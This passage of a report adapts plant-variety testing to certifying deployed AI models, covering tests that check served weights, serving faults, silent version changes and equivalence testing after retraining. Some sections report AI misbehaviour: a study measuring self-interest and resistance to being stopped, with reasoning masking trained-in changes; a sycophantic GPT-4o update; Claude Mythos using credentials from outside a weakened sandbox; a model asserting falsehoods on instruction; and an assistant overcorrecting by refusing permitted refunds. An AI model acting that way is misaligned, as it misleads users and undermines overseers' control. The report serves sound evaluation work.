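As in the pelargonium comparison, the test is whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do, but here the difference is a number. If similarity is 0.42 within the service, 0.40 within the reference and 0.35 between the two (invented figures), the difference is 0.42 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.35) = 0.12. To see whether chance could produce that, the customer pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of those shuffles give 0.12 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

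Gao and colleagues tried this on five models, using 25 requests, an average of ten answers to each, and a limit of 50 tokens per answer. They compared each original model with compressed and watermarked versions. Watermarking subtly biases the choice of words so that the provider can recognise the text later. The median chance of detecting the change was 77.4 per cent. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit calculation. It had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test requests were Wikipedia passages.

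Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights published by Meta, the models' developer. Chance alone would flag one or two at the 5 per cent level used in their simulations. Some services were further from the published weights than a different model would have been. The services have probably changed since, so the result is best read as evidence that the model name a service lists does little to guarantee that it matches the published weights.

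The test can compare two instances of the refund assistant directly, without reference weights. The shop could collect answers from Ireland and Poland and check whether they have the same source.

### Tests that use the model's own probabilities

An examiner who has a copy of the weights can run more sensitive tests. *DiFR* describes one by Zhu and colleagues (2025), the rank-based uniformity test. For each request, the examiner takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks them all by how likely the local copy was to produce them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many requests its ranks should spread evenly. A cluster at one end suggests a different model. The test doesn't need the service's cooperation, but according to *DiFR* it can't reliably detect 8-bit compression.

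*DiFR*'s own method removes most of the randomness instead of averaging over it. When the software chooses a token, it gives every candidate a score, adds a random amount to each, and takes the highest total. The random amounts come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. If the service and the examiner use the same seed, the examiner can replay the answer and predict nearly every token (more than 98 per cent matched in the experiments).

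When a token doesn't match, the examiner measures how far its total falls below that of the token the examiner's copy chose. Suppose the copy gives "approved" a total of 5.5 and "declined" 5.4, but the service wrote "declined". Rounding could explain that gap of 0.1, but a gap of 3 would be very hard to explain that way. When an unaltered Llama model ran on the same set-up as the examiner's, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12. With 4-bit compression, one in 1,000 had a gap above 2.69. The examiner averages the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the result with what set-ups running the unaltered model produce.

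A more sensitive version compares compact summaries of the model's internal activity. It needs only a couple of tokens, but the provider has to record and send the summaries. The comparison also can't check how the service chose its words, because a provider could write any text and then run it through the correct model.

| Test | What the examiner needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the service and from a reference | Compression or watermarking, with a median chance of 77 per cent from about 250 answers |
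| Rank-based uniformity test | Answers from the service, and a local copy of the model | Changes in the distribution of answers, but not reliably 8-bit compression |
| *DiFR*, from text | The weights, and a shared seed or temperature zero | 4-bit compression in about 300 tokens, and subtler changes in a few thousand |
| *DiFR*, from internal activity | The weights, and summaries from the provider | 4-bit compression in two tokens |

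*DiFR* also includes a small audit from November 2025, which sent 2,000 requests at temperature zero to five companies serving the same Llama model. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit compression it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with older system instructions, which probably explains much of their gap. A large gap therefore shows that something differs, and the examiner still has to find out what. A dishonest provider could also pass such an audit by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

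Like COYU, *DiFR* sets its limit from comparable cases, so the limit depends on which cases are chosen. With one Qwen model, an alternative serving program differed from the reference about as much as a mild form of compression did. *DiFR* treats this difference as too large to be harmless noise and leaves that program out of its main comparison. Even without it, the accepted mixture of chips produced enough variation to hide a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. When the examiner used the same set-up as the service, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal that change. A certificate that permits many kinds of hardware therefore makes small faults harder to detect, unless the test centre calibrates each kind separately.

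None of these tests measures how instances handle refunds, and two instances that match on Wikipedia passages may still treat sad stories differently. But the tests are a good way to choose which instances to give a longer behavioural test.

### Anthropic's serving faults

In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults in its service. *DiFR* summarises one of them, a bug that prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some got computer code with obvious syntax errors.

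The bug was in the software that serves the model, so a hash of the stored weights would presumably have matched throughout. Testing the model before release wouldn't have revealed the bug either, unless the testers used the same faulty software.

A fault like this is easy to miss in an overall average. Suppose one server in twenty has a bug that raises its rate of forbidden approvals from 2 to 10 per cent (invented rates). The overall average rises only to 2.4 per cent, which is just two standard errors above 2 per cent even with 5,000 requests. A hundred requests to the faulty server alone would produce about ten forbidden approvals instead of two. The shop should therefore record which server answered each request and analyse each server separately.

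*DiFR* simulated rare sampling faults by making the software choose 1 per cent of tokens at random from the model's top few candidates. When it chose from only the top two, the average gap did not reveal the fault in the larger Qwen model, but counting only the very largest gaps revealed it with 10,000 tokens. An examiner should therefore check the largest gaps as well as the average.

### Different answers under the name Sonnet 5

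Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, detected a change in a service from one day to the next. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imaginary reforms twice a day, in a new chat each time. The two daily runs used identical prompts, so differences between them aren't due to the date or the wording. For Claude Sonnet 5 and three of the other configurations, the two scores for the same presidential action differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

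Vasilyev also asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day when its knowledge ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026. Its other answers changed on the same days:

| Daily average | Six "August" days | 23 "January" days |
|---|---|---|
| Length of comments, in characters | 82.5 | 71.0 |
| Score for reforms, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.67 |
| How contested it rated the reforms, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.78 |
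| Presidential actions scored zero | 4.6% | 2.1% |

Vasilyev left out one day on which the model gave both dates, then checked each difference against all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one in reform scores about four times in 10,000. The most persuasive detail comes from 22 September, in the middle of the unusual period, when the model gave January again for one day and its comment length and contestedness ratings also returned to normal.

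A different model or configuration was probably running under the same name, but Vasilyev could not confirm that. A model's statement about its own knowledge is weak evidence of its identity, but it is more useful here because it split the days into two groups without reference to the scores. The size and confidence of the scores for presidential actions hardly changed, so anyone who checked only those would probably have missed the difference.

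Two other services changed during the same month. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days just before its successor came out, and at one setting its share of zero scores rose to 14 per cent. It gave the same knowledge date throughout, so asking for it would not have exposed the change. After Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new system, its chatbot wrote comments three to four times as long. Mistral was moving its customers in phases, so for a time two people using the same product could have been talking to different systems.

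Vasilyev used consumer chat pages, where providers don't promise to keep a model fixed. A business that pays for a named version through a programming interface may get more consistent service, but it would be unwise to assume so without testing.

### A sampling plan for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop's 50 instances run in three regions, on two types of chip, and in two configurations, one for the website and one for the phone app. That makes 12 combinations, with about four instances in each. With so few instances, the shop can test them all. It sends each one the same 500 forbidden requests, or 25,000 in total, and starts every conversation with an empty memory. (Instances that will share a memory in use also need the separate group trial.)

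The shop should also spread the trial over ten days, at both busy and quiet hours, with 50 requests per instance each day. Testing Sonnet 5 on one random day of Vasilyev's month would have given a 20 per cent chance of hitting at least one of the six unusual days, and ten random days would have raised that to 93 per cent. Each instance should get the 500 requests in its own random order, because otherwise a day with harder requests would look like a day on which the service had changed.

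If the usual rate is 2 per cent, the results can answer three questions:

- **Is any single instance odd?** The shop investigates an instance with 22 or more approvals. There is only a 3 per cent chance that any of 50 healthy instances would reach that number. It also investigates a count of 0 or 1, since that instance may be refusing everybody.
- **Does a region, chip or configuration make a difference?** Each chip type has about 12,500 answers, so the trial has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of half a percentage point between the two. It should also compare the 12 combinations, in case a fault appears only in, say, the phone app in one region.
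- **Did the whole service change on some day?** Each day brings 2,500 answers. A day on which the rate doubled to 4 per cent would be about seven standard errors above the usual level.

The first check catches badly broken instances but often misses slightly faulty ones. An instance that approves 10 per cent of forbidden refunds will almost certainly exceed the limit, but one that approves 4 per cent will do so only about a third of the time. The shop can send 500 new requests to any instance with a fairly high count, such as 17 or more. If no faulty instance is found, the certificate should include how large a difference the trial could have detected, rather than a claim that the instances are identical.

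### What a hash check makes unnecessary

If the hashes of the weights match, the shop doesn't need to check its copies for differences in their weights, the counterpart to genetic variation in plants. Before sending any test requests, it can also hash the system instructions, settings and serving software, which would reveal an instance that still had last Christmas's 60-day refund policy.

Once all these files match, the size of the trial depends mainly on the number of different set-ups. A provider with 5,000 instances in the same 12 set-ups could test a few from each, but it would have to test more to find individual faulty machines. By the off-type calculation, finding no clear fault in 299 randomly chosen instances would indicate that fewer than 1 per cent are faulty, provided each test is long enough to reveal the fault.

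Hashes don't cover what happens while the system runs. The order-lookup tool may respond differently in one region, a chip may be defective, or the provider may send some requests to another model when demand is high. Engineers need behavioural tests to catch these problems, however carefully they have checked the files.

A shop that only buys answers has to rely on the provider for hashes, but it can compare regions itself using Gao and colleagues' test, which takes about 250 short answers from each region. If two regions differ, the shop should compare their refund decisions, because the difference may be something harmless, such as a different greeting.

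## Stability: comparing a retrained version with the last one

The checks on the shop's 50 instances cover only one version of the refund assistant. When the developer retrains the model, the shop has to check whether the new version treats late refunds as the old one did. In a plant variety trial, this comes under stability, the criterion examiners test least.

### How plant offices judge stability

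UPOV says that offices don't usually run stability tests that give results as certain as those for distinctness and uniformity. Experience with many types of variety has shown that a uniform variety is normally stable too, so offices infer stability from uniformity. If that inference is wrong, the breeder will sooner or later be unable to supply plants that match the description, and the office may then cancel the breeder's right.

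The inference works because a field of wheat is itself a result of reproduction. Many parent plants produced the seed, and if 2,000 of their offspring look alike, the parents probably differed little in the genes that matter. The next generation will come from those offspring, so it will probably look alike too. Cross-pollinated rye varies more, but each generation reshuffles much the same collection of genes. The inference can still fail. The Williams 82 soybean looked uniform even though its plants differed over nearly half a chromosome, and a seed producer who happened to multiply only some of those plants would have changed the variety without noticing. UPOV's *Examining Stability* (2011) therefore makes stability depend partly on the maintainer keeping the variety true to type.

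For AI models, uniformity across copies is no evidence of stability across retraining. All 50 instances of the refund assistant come from one training run, so their agreement shows only that the copying worked. They would agree just as well if the training process were very unpredictable. Grafted apple trees are a closer comparison than wheat. The trees in a Bramley orchard are nearly identical because each is a piece of an older tree. Their uniformity is good evidence about the next graft, but not about a tree grown from a Bramley pip, which will bear different apples. Copying a model is like taking a graft, and retraining it is more like sowing a pip.

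### Growing two generations together

Some offices routinely test stability directly. For beans, the Australian office asks the breeder for two lots of seed from different propagation cycles and sows them side by side. The variety is stable if the two lots match in their relevant characteristics. UPOV describes the same approach for hybrids.

For apple varieties that began as a mutation, New Zealand requires the trees in the trial to come from at least the second round of propagation, and no more than 20 per cent of them should come from any one stick of budwood (a cut shoot whose buds the grower grafts). This is presumably because a mutation may affect only part of a shoot, so trees from one stick could all share a peculiarity that other trees of the variety lack.

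For the parent lines of hybrid maize, the French office produces the next generation itself. In the first year, it self-pollinates some plants grown from the submitted seed. In the second year, it takes six of the resulting ears, sows the seed from each in its own row, and compares the rows with a plot of the original seed. The line is stable if at least five of the six rows conform.

This is a lenient test. If each row has an 80 per cent chance of conforming, all six conform 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶) and exactly five conform 39 per cent of the time (6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2), so the line passes 66 per cent of the time. A line whose rows conform 95 per cent of the time passes 97 per cent of the time, and one whose rows conform half the time still passes 11 per cent of the time. To limit the 80 per cent line to a 5 per cent chance of passing, the office would need 22 rows with no more than one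 failure. Six rows are probably enough for maize because the uniformity trial has already provided most of the evidence, but that trial provides none for a model.

### Two versions side by side, or six training runs

The Australian test is easy to apply to retrained models. The shop sends the same requests to the old and new versions, with the same blocking and blind scoring as in any other comparison of two models. It has to do this while the old version is still available, so it needs notice before the provider retires that version.

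The French test would require the developer to train the model six times with the same data and code, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples). The test centre would then compare each new model with the certified one. Six training runs are affordable for fine-tuning but extremely expensive for retraining a large model from scratch.

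The French rule also has a safeguard worth copying. When the office relies partly on the breeder's own trial, it asks for six unthreshed ears and threshes them itself, so it knows that the seed in each row came from a single ear. A developer could defeat the AI version of this test by training 20 models and submitting the best six, so it should register its random seeds before training.

New Zealand's budwood rule suggests another safeguard. Developers build a language model in stages, starting with a long pretraining run on a huge body of text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between small models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.81 between models from separate runs on the same data. Six fine-tuned models that share one pretrained parent are therefore like six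 trees from one stick of budwood. They show how much fine-tuning varies, but not what would happen if the developer repeated the whole process.

A side-by-side comparison is enough if the certificate covers only the version the developer releases, since that is the only version customers use. If the developer wants the certificate to cover its training method, so that later models made the same way need less testing, the shop needs repeated training runs.

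### How much training runs differ

The evidence on repeated training comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed. Their overall accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same, but their individual answers varied. Two runs of the same size typically agreed with a kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement.

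If refunds follow the same pattern, two versions of the assistant could each approve 2 per cent of forbidden refunds, but for different customers. One might approve them after stories of bereavement and the other after threats of a bad review. The average would hide this change, so the shop should also compare the versions situation by situation. The null test measures how often one version disagrees with itself, and only disagreement between versions above that rate matters.

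Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, with accuracy that dropped suddenly during training. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size. Statistics calculated from the weights began to diverge well before the test scores fell. But reliably predicting the final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the developer would have avoided little training by stopping a bad run early.

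Larger models may be more consistent. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far models from different training runs differ in the probabilities they give to the next piece of text. The models first become more alike, then move sharply apart, and then slowly converge again. Larger models converge faster in this last phase, which the smaller ones never reach. A kappa of 0.5 may well be too pessimistic for the largest commercial models, though it would be risky to assume that they have converged on everything that matters to a customer.

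Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of instructions, five times each with different seeds. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each fine-tuned model fulfilled. The widest of the many gaps they examined was between 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, and random sampling of answers could explain about half of it. The direction of the change was much more reliable, since every fine-tuned model fulfilled more unsafe requests than the original did.

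In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, even the direction of the difference between two scoring rules was unreliable. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. It ran each rule three times and measured how far the model's actions depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under the first rule, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the second. With only one run of each, the first rule could have looked better, worse or much worse than the second, depending on the random seeds.

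A developer who wants to know whether new training data changed the assistant has to count each training run, rather than each answer, as one piece of evidence. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that varying only the random seed produced about twice as much variation as the usual error bar, which reflects only the sample of test questions. Suppose the refund assistant's rate of forbidden approvals has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across repeated training runs (an invented figure). Two single runs on identical data would then typically differ by about 0.7 points. If the rate is 0.6 points higher in a version trained on new data, the new data may have had no effect, and a million more test requests would not show whether it did.

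The number of runs also limits what a statistical test can show. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reduces each training run to one score and checks how often randomly regrouping the runs would produce a difference at least as large. Three runs of an old method and three of a new one can be divided into two equal groups in 20 ways. Even if all three new runs did worse than all three old ones, a split that extreme in either direction would occur by chance 2 times in 20, or 10 per cent of the time. With four runs of each, the figure is 2 in 70, or about 3 per cent, so a developer needs at least four runs of each method for this test to reach the usual 5 per cent level.

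The shop doesn't need to know the cause. If the version it is about to receive approves more forbidden refunds, the shop will lose money whether the new data or an unlucky random seed caused the increase.

### Showing that nothing important has changed

Suppose forbidden approvals rise from 2.0 per cent in the old version to 2.6 per cent in the new one. The figures are invented, and the trials are independent. With n trials per version, the standard error of the difference is

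√(0.020 × 0.980 / n + 0.026 × 0.974 / n)

With 1,000 trials per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.67 percentage points. A rise of 0.6 points is smaller than that, so it isn't statistically significant, but the result is also compatible with a rise of 1.5 points. A significance test can provide evidence that two versions differ, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that they are the same. Treating it as proof that they are would also reward developers for running fewer trials, because the fewer they run, the less likely they are to find a significant change.

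Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the developer. The shop and the developer first agree on an equivalence margin, the largest change they will treat as irrelevant. They then test two claims, each at the 5 per cent level: that the rate has not risen by more than the margin, and that it has not fallen by more than the margin. In practice, they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the change and check that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each test leaves out 5 per cent at one end.

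With a margin of 1 point, the results are as follows:

| | 1,000 trials per version | 10,000 trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard error | 0.67 points | 0.21 points |
| Chance of so large a difference if nothing had changed | 37% | 0.5% |
| Statistically significant change? | No | Yes |
| 90% interval for the true change | −0.5 to +1.7 points | +0.25 to +0.95 points |
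| Change within 1 point? | Not shown | Yes |

The larger trial shows that the assistant has changed and that the change is small enough to accept. Both can be true because the significance test compares the change with zero, while the equivalence test compares it with 1 point. The smaller trial supports neither conclusion.

Showing that two versions are equivalent takes many trials. If both have a true rate of 2 per cent, the shop needs about 3,400 trials of each for an 80 per cent chance of showing that their rates are within 1 percentage point of each other. If the true rate has risen by half a point, it needs about 10,900 of each. A developer who expects a small change therefore has a good reason to run many trials.

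Choosing the margin is harder than doing the calculation. A margin of 1 point is looser than it sounds, because it would allow a 2 per cent rate to rise by almost half. At 200,000 forbidden requests a year, the figure invented earlier, a rise of 0.6 points means 1,200 more wrongful refunds. The shop can weigh those refunds against the benefits of the new version. A margin of 1 point would be absurd for disclosing customers' addresses, and the shop should hold every version to the same absolute limit on such disclosures.

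Small changes can also accumulate. If each of five updates raised the rate by 0.6 percentage points, each might pass a comparison with the version before it, while the rate climbed from 2 to 5 per cent. The shop should therefore compare each new version with both the last one and the one first certified. Wheat examiners avoid the same problem by checking replacement seed against the definitive seed in cold storage.

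### Kaplan's study of fine-tuned models

Kaplan's October 2026 study is the most complete attempt to measure this kind of change with known precision. It used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly.

The battery had three parts. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions appeared in six paraphrases. The third part contained 35 harmful requests. Kaplan chose the first two tests after a preliminary trial of seven behaviours, in which the overall score hardly moved although self-interest had clearly worsened. A shop that relied on one overall score could miss such a change.

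Before looking for changes, Kaplan ran a null test on 40 set-ups, asking each one every question twice. For self-interest, the difference between the two samples appeared significant in two of the 40, as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. When the judge model rescored the same answers, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. It contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise, so more questions would have improved precision far more than a better judge.

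Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the battery would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, it was about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned first. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, because their answers varied more. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a small part of a battery may detect only very large changes.

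To produce changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones and keeping the rest of the training the same. The baseline was a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever its content. Training on correct answers alone cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off.

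The table gives the results for Qwen. The middle columns show how far the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell below the baseline. The last column shows how much the model's internal activity associated with seeking power shifted, as a share of the shift produced by wholly harmful training.

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off | Internal reading |
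|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Llama also got steadily worse, falling by 19 points at a 75 per cent share and 31 at 100 per cent. The training had changed Qwen even at lower shares, but reasoning before it answered kept most of the change out of its answers.

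A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run with the model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off unfinished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, though this result is less certain. Kaplan also checked whether the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then wrote a good one to conceal it, which happened in only 6 of 349 replies.

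Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Nearly all of Qwen's answers were acceptable when it reasoned, which left little room for differences to show and may explain part of the effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fall of 30 points would have been visible.

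With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers was within 3 points of the baseline, so it would have passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. That result would have been correct for the set-up tested but badly wrong for the same weights with reasoning off. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so if the refund assistant reasons before it answers, the shop should compare the old and new versions with reasoning on and off, even if it intends to leave reasoning on. The assistant needn't lose its certificate over a change that appears only with reasoning off, but such a change shows that the certificate depends on that setting.

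Repeated training runs agreed more closely here than in Fraser and colleagues' study. Two Qwen models trained on wholly harmful answers with different random seeds fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points. The internal readings were less repeatable, and on some traits two runs differed by about a fifth of the full shift. These readings also changed after harmless training, so they are better evidence that a model has changed than that it has become worse.

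The study covers two small models, only chat questions, and changes that Kaplan induced on purpose. Most training mixtures had only one run, including those at 90 and 95 per cent, where the change became visible. Kaplan also didn't fix the equivalence margins before measuring, as an official trial must. It is still unknown whether reasoning hides changes as thoroughly in the largest models.

### Changes under one product name

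Commercial models also change without being renamed. The earlier example of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on prime numbers comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, but did better on questions that required combining several facts. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code. A single verdict that the service had improved or deteriorated would have been wrong for some users.

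Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 through a programming interface in October 2025 and compared it with an August test of a model with the same name, using the same opening messages. They had another AI model play a user who held conspiracy theories or showed signs of psychosis or mania, in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. They counted harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but helpful ones were ahead by a similar factor in October.

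Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and a judge model graded both sets. But the older ChatGPT-4o behaved much the same in both months, so a change in the testing procedure is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI can also point the model's name in the interface, "gpt-5-chat-latest", at newer versions. The shop should avoid such names and ask for a dated version wherever the provider offers one.

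That change was an improvement, but an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed the company's tests.

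The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback and memory, and more recent data. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A developer therefore has to test the finished model to show that a new version is stable, because testing each change separately isn't enough.

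When OpenAI tested the finished model, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

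A battery of equivalence tests could have failed in the same way, because it covers only the behaviours on its list. UPOV, by contrast, lets examiners consider any obvious characteristic when they judge a plant variety's stability, even if it isn't in the guidelines for that crop. An AI test centre should have the same freedom. Before it approves a new version, several people should read answers from both versions, without knowing which is which, and report anything that seems different. The centre can then write new test requests to check whether the difference is real.

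### Wanted and unwanted change

So far, change has mostly counted as a fault, as it does under the plant rules. If a wheat variety described as susceptible to a disease became resistant to it, the variety would no longer match its description, even if farmers welcomed the change. But developers usually retrain a model because they want to change it.

Anthropic's recent models are a good example. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to contain an AI agent. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. An equivalence test with any reasonable margin would have rejected the new version for behaving better. (The improvement in real use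 may be smaller, since Mythos 5.2 so often suspects that it is being tested.)

The version between them, Mythos 5.1, also changed in a way few customers would have wanted. Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's testing, reports that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances it was more likely to follow system instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A business that needs to give its customers accurate information would want to know that before upgrading.

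One solution is to sort the behaviours before the trial according to how they may change:

- **Behaviours that must hold** need an equivalence test in both directions. The share of cases that the refund assistant passes to staff belongs here, because a rise would overload the staff and a fall might mean that it was deciding difficult cases by itself.
- **Behaviours that may improve in one direction only** need a test that they haven't become worse by more than the margin. Forbidden approvals may fall as far as the developer can make them. This also takes fewer trials. If the true rate is 2 per cent in both versions, about 2,400 trials of each give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of 1 point, compared with 3,400 for equivalence in both directions.
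- **Behaviours that may move freely** need only a record of the change. Opening a reply with an apology is one.

A one-way rule can reward a bad solution, since an assistant that refused every refund would never approve a forbidden one. Each behaviour judged by such a rule therefore needs a second measure that would get worse if the developer overcorrected. For forbidden approvals, that measure is the share of permitted refunds that the assistant wrongly refuses.

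Here are invented results for a retrained assistant, with 10,000 independent trials of each version for every behaviour:

| Behaviour | Rule | Old | New | 90% interval for the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases passed to staff | Must hold within 2 points | 12.0% | 12.8% | 0.0 to +1.6 points | Pass |
| Forbidden refunds approved | May fall, but not rise by 1 point | 2.0% | 0.8% | −1.5 to −0.9 | Pass |
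| Permitted refunds refused | May fall, but not rise by 1 point | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.1 to +1.9 | Fail |
| Replies that open with an apology | May move freely | 40% | 75% | +34 to +36 | Recorded |

The developer has more than halved the forbidden approvals, apparently by making the assistant stricter with everyone. If most requests are for permitted refunds, the new version will make more wrong decisions in total than the old one. The shop might still prefer the new version if forbidden refunds are very expensive, but it should choose that tradeoff deliberately rather than learn about it from complaints.

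As with the other rules of the trial, the developer and the shop have to agree on the sorting and the test requests before anyone sees the results. The choice of requests can affect the direction of the measured change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics gave far fewer harmful answers than the original on one safety benchmark and more on another.

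Customers of a general-purpose model will disagree about the sorting. When GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions, a bank might have welcomed the change, while a researcher studying public opinion might have lost a useful tool. A developer can't promise every customer that every behaviour will stay the same, and a long list of fixed behaviours would make faults harder to correct. It seems more practical for the developer to give everyone a short list of guarantees, mostly that serious harms won't become more common, and for each business to add the few behaviours its service depends on. The refund shop might need to add only the first three rows of the table.

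## Issuing a certificate and keeping it valid

Once the shop and the developer have agreed which behaviours may change, somebody has to run the trial, sign the certificate and decide when it stops applying. Plant authorities treat granting a right and checking the variety afterwards as separate jobs. They use a DUS trial to decide whether a variety qualifies for the right, and later checks to establish whether the seed on sale is still that variety.

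### Who runs the trial

Plant offices can choose who grows a candidate variety, and New Zealand has combined several arrangements. *Variety testing in New Zealand (1987 Act)*, a guideline from the country's intellectual property office (IPONZ), describes those used for applications filed before 24 January 2023. The office tested most agricultural species itself, and research or industry bodies tested most fruit. Officials inspected most ornamental plants on a property the owner had organised, and most vegetable breeders ran their own trials. The office could also accept a foreign test report for any species.

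A 1993 declaration in UPOV's *Arrangements for DUS Testing* (2005) sets four conditions for trials that breeders run. The breeder must:

- follow guidelines that the office has set or accepted;
- keep the trial going until the office has decided or no longer needs it;
- let authorised people in;
- deposit a sample of the variety if the office asks for one.

An AI developer that tested its own model could meet similar conditions by keeping the tested version running until the decision, letting examiners send their own requests, and depositing the weights or at least a hash of them.

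UPOV also has a compromise for distinctness, the Match method. The breeder runs the first year's trial and declares how the candidate differs from similar varieties, for example that it is taller. In the second year the authority checks whether the difference is significant and in the declared direction.

Suppose the developer of the refund assistant reports that its new version cuts forbidden approvals from 2.0 to 0.8 per cent (invented figures). An outside evaluator could check this with new requests. If the claim is true, about 1,200 trials of each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, would need about 1,500 trials of each version.

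The evaluator should limit the number of claims, because a long list would probably include one that passed by chance. The method also tests only what the developer chooses to claim, and a developer is unlikely to report that its new version discloses more addresses. The evaluator therefore needs its own list of serious harms to test.

### Australian examiners who test their own varieties

In *Ownership and Objectivity*, MacDonald (2024) used interviews and site visits to study how people judge new varieties in Australia and four European countries. The European offices test centrally and keep large collections of known varieties. Australia has no central collection. An accredited expert, known as a Qualified Person, usually runs the trial, often for the expert's own variety.

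The Qualified Person proposes which known varieties to grow beside the candidate, often only one to four. The national office approves the proposed varieties and the trial plan beforehand. One official considered the choice of varieties the most important step, because the trial leaves doubt if it omits the most similar variety.

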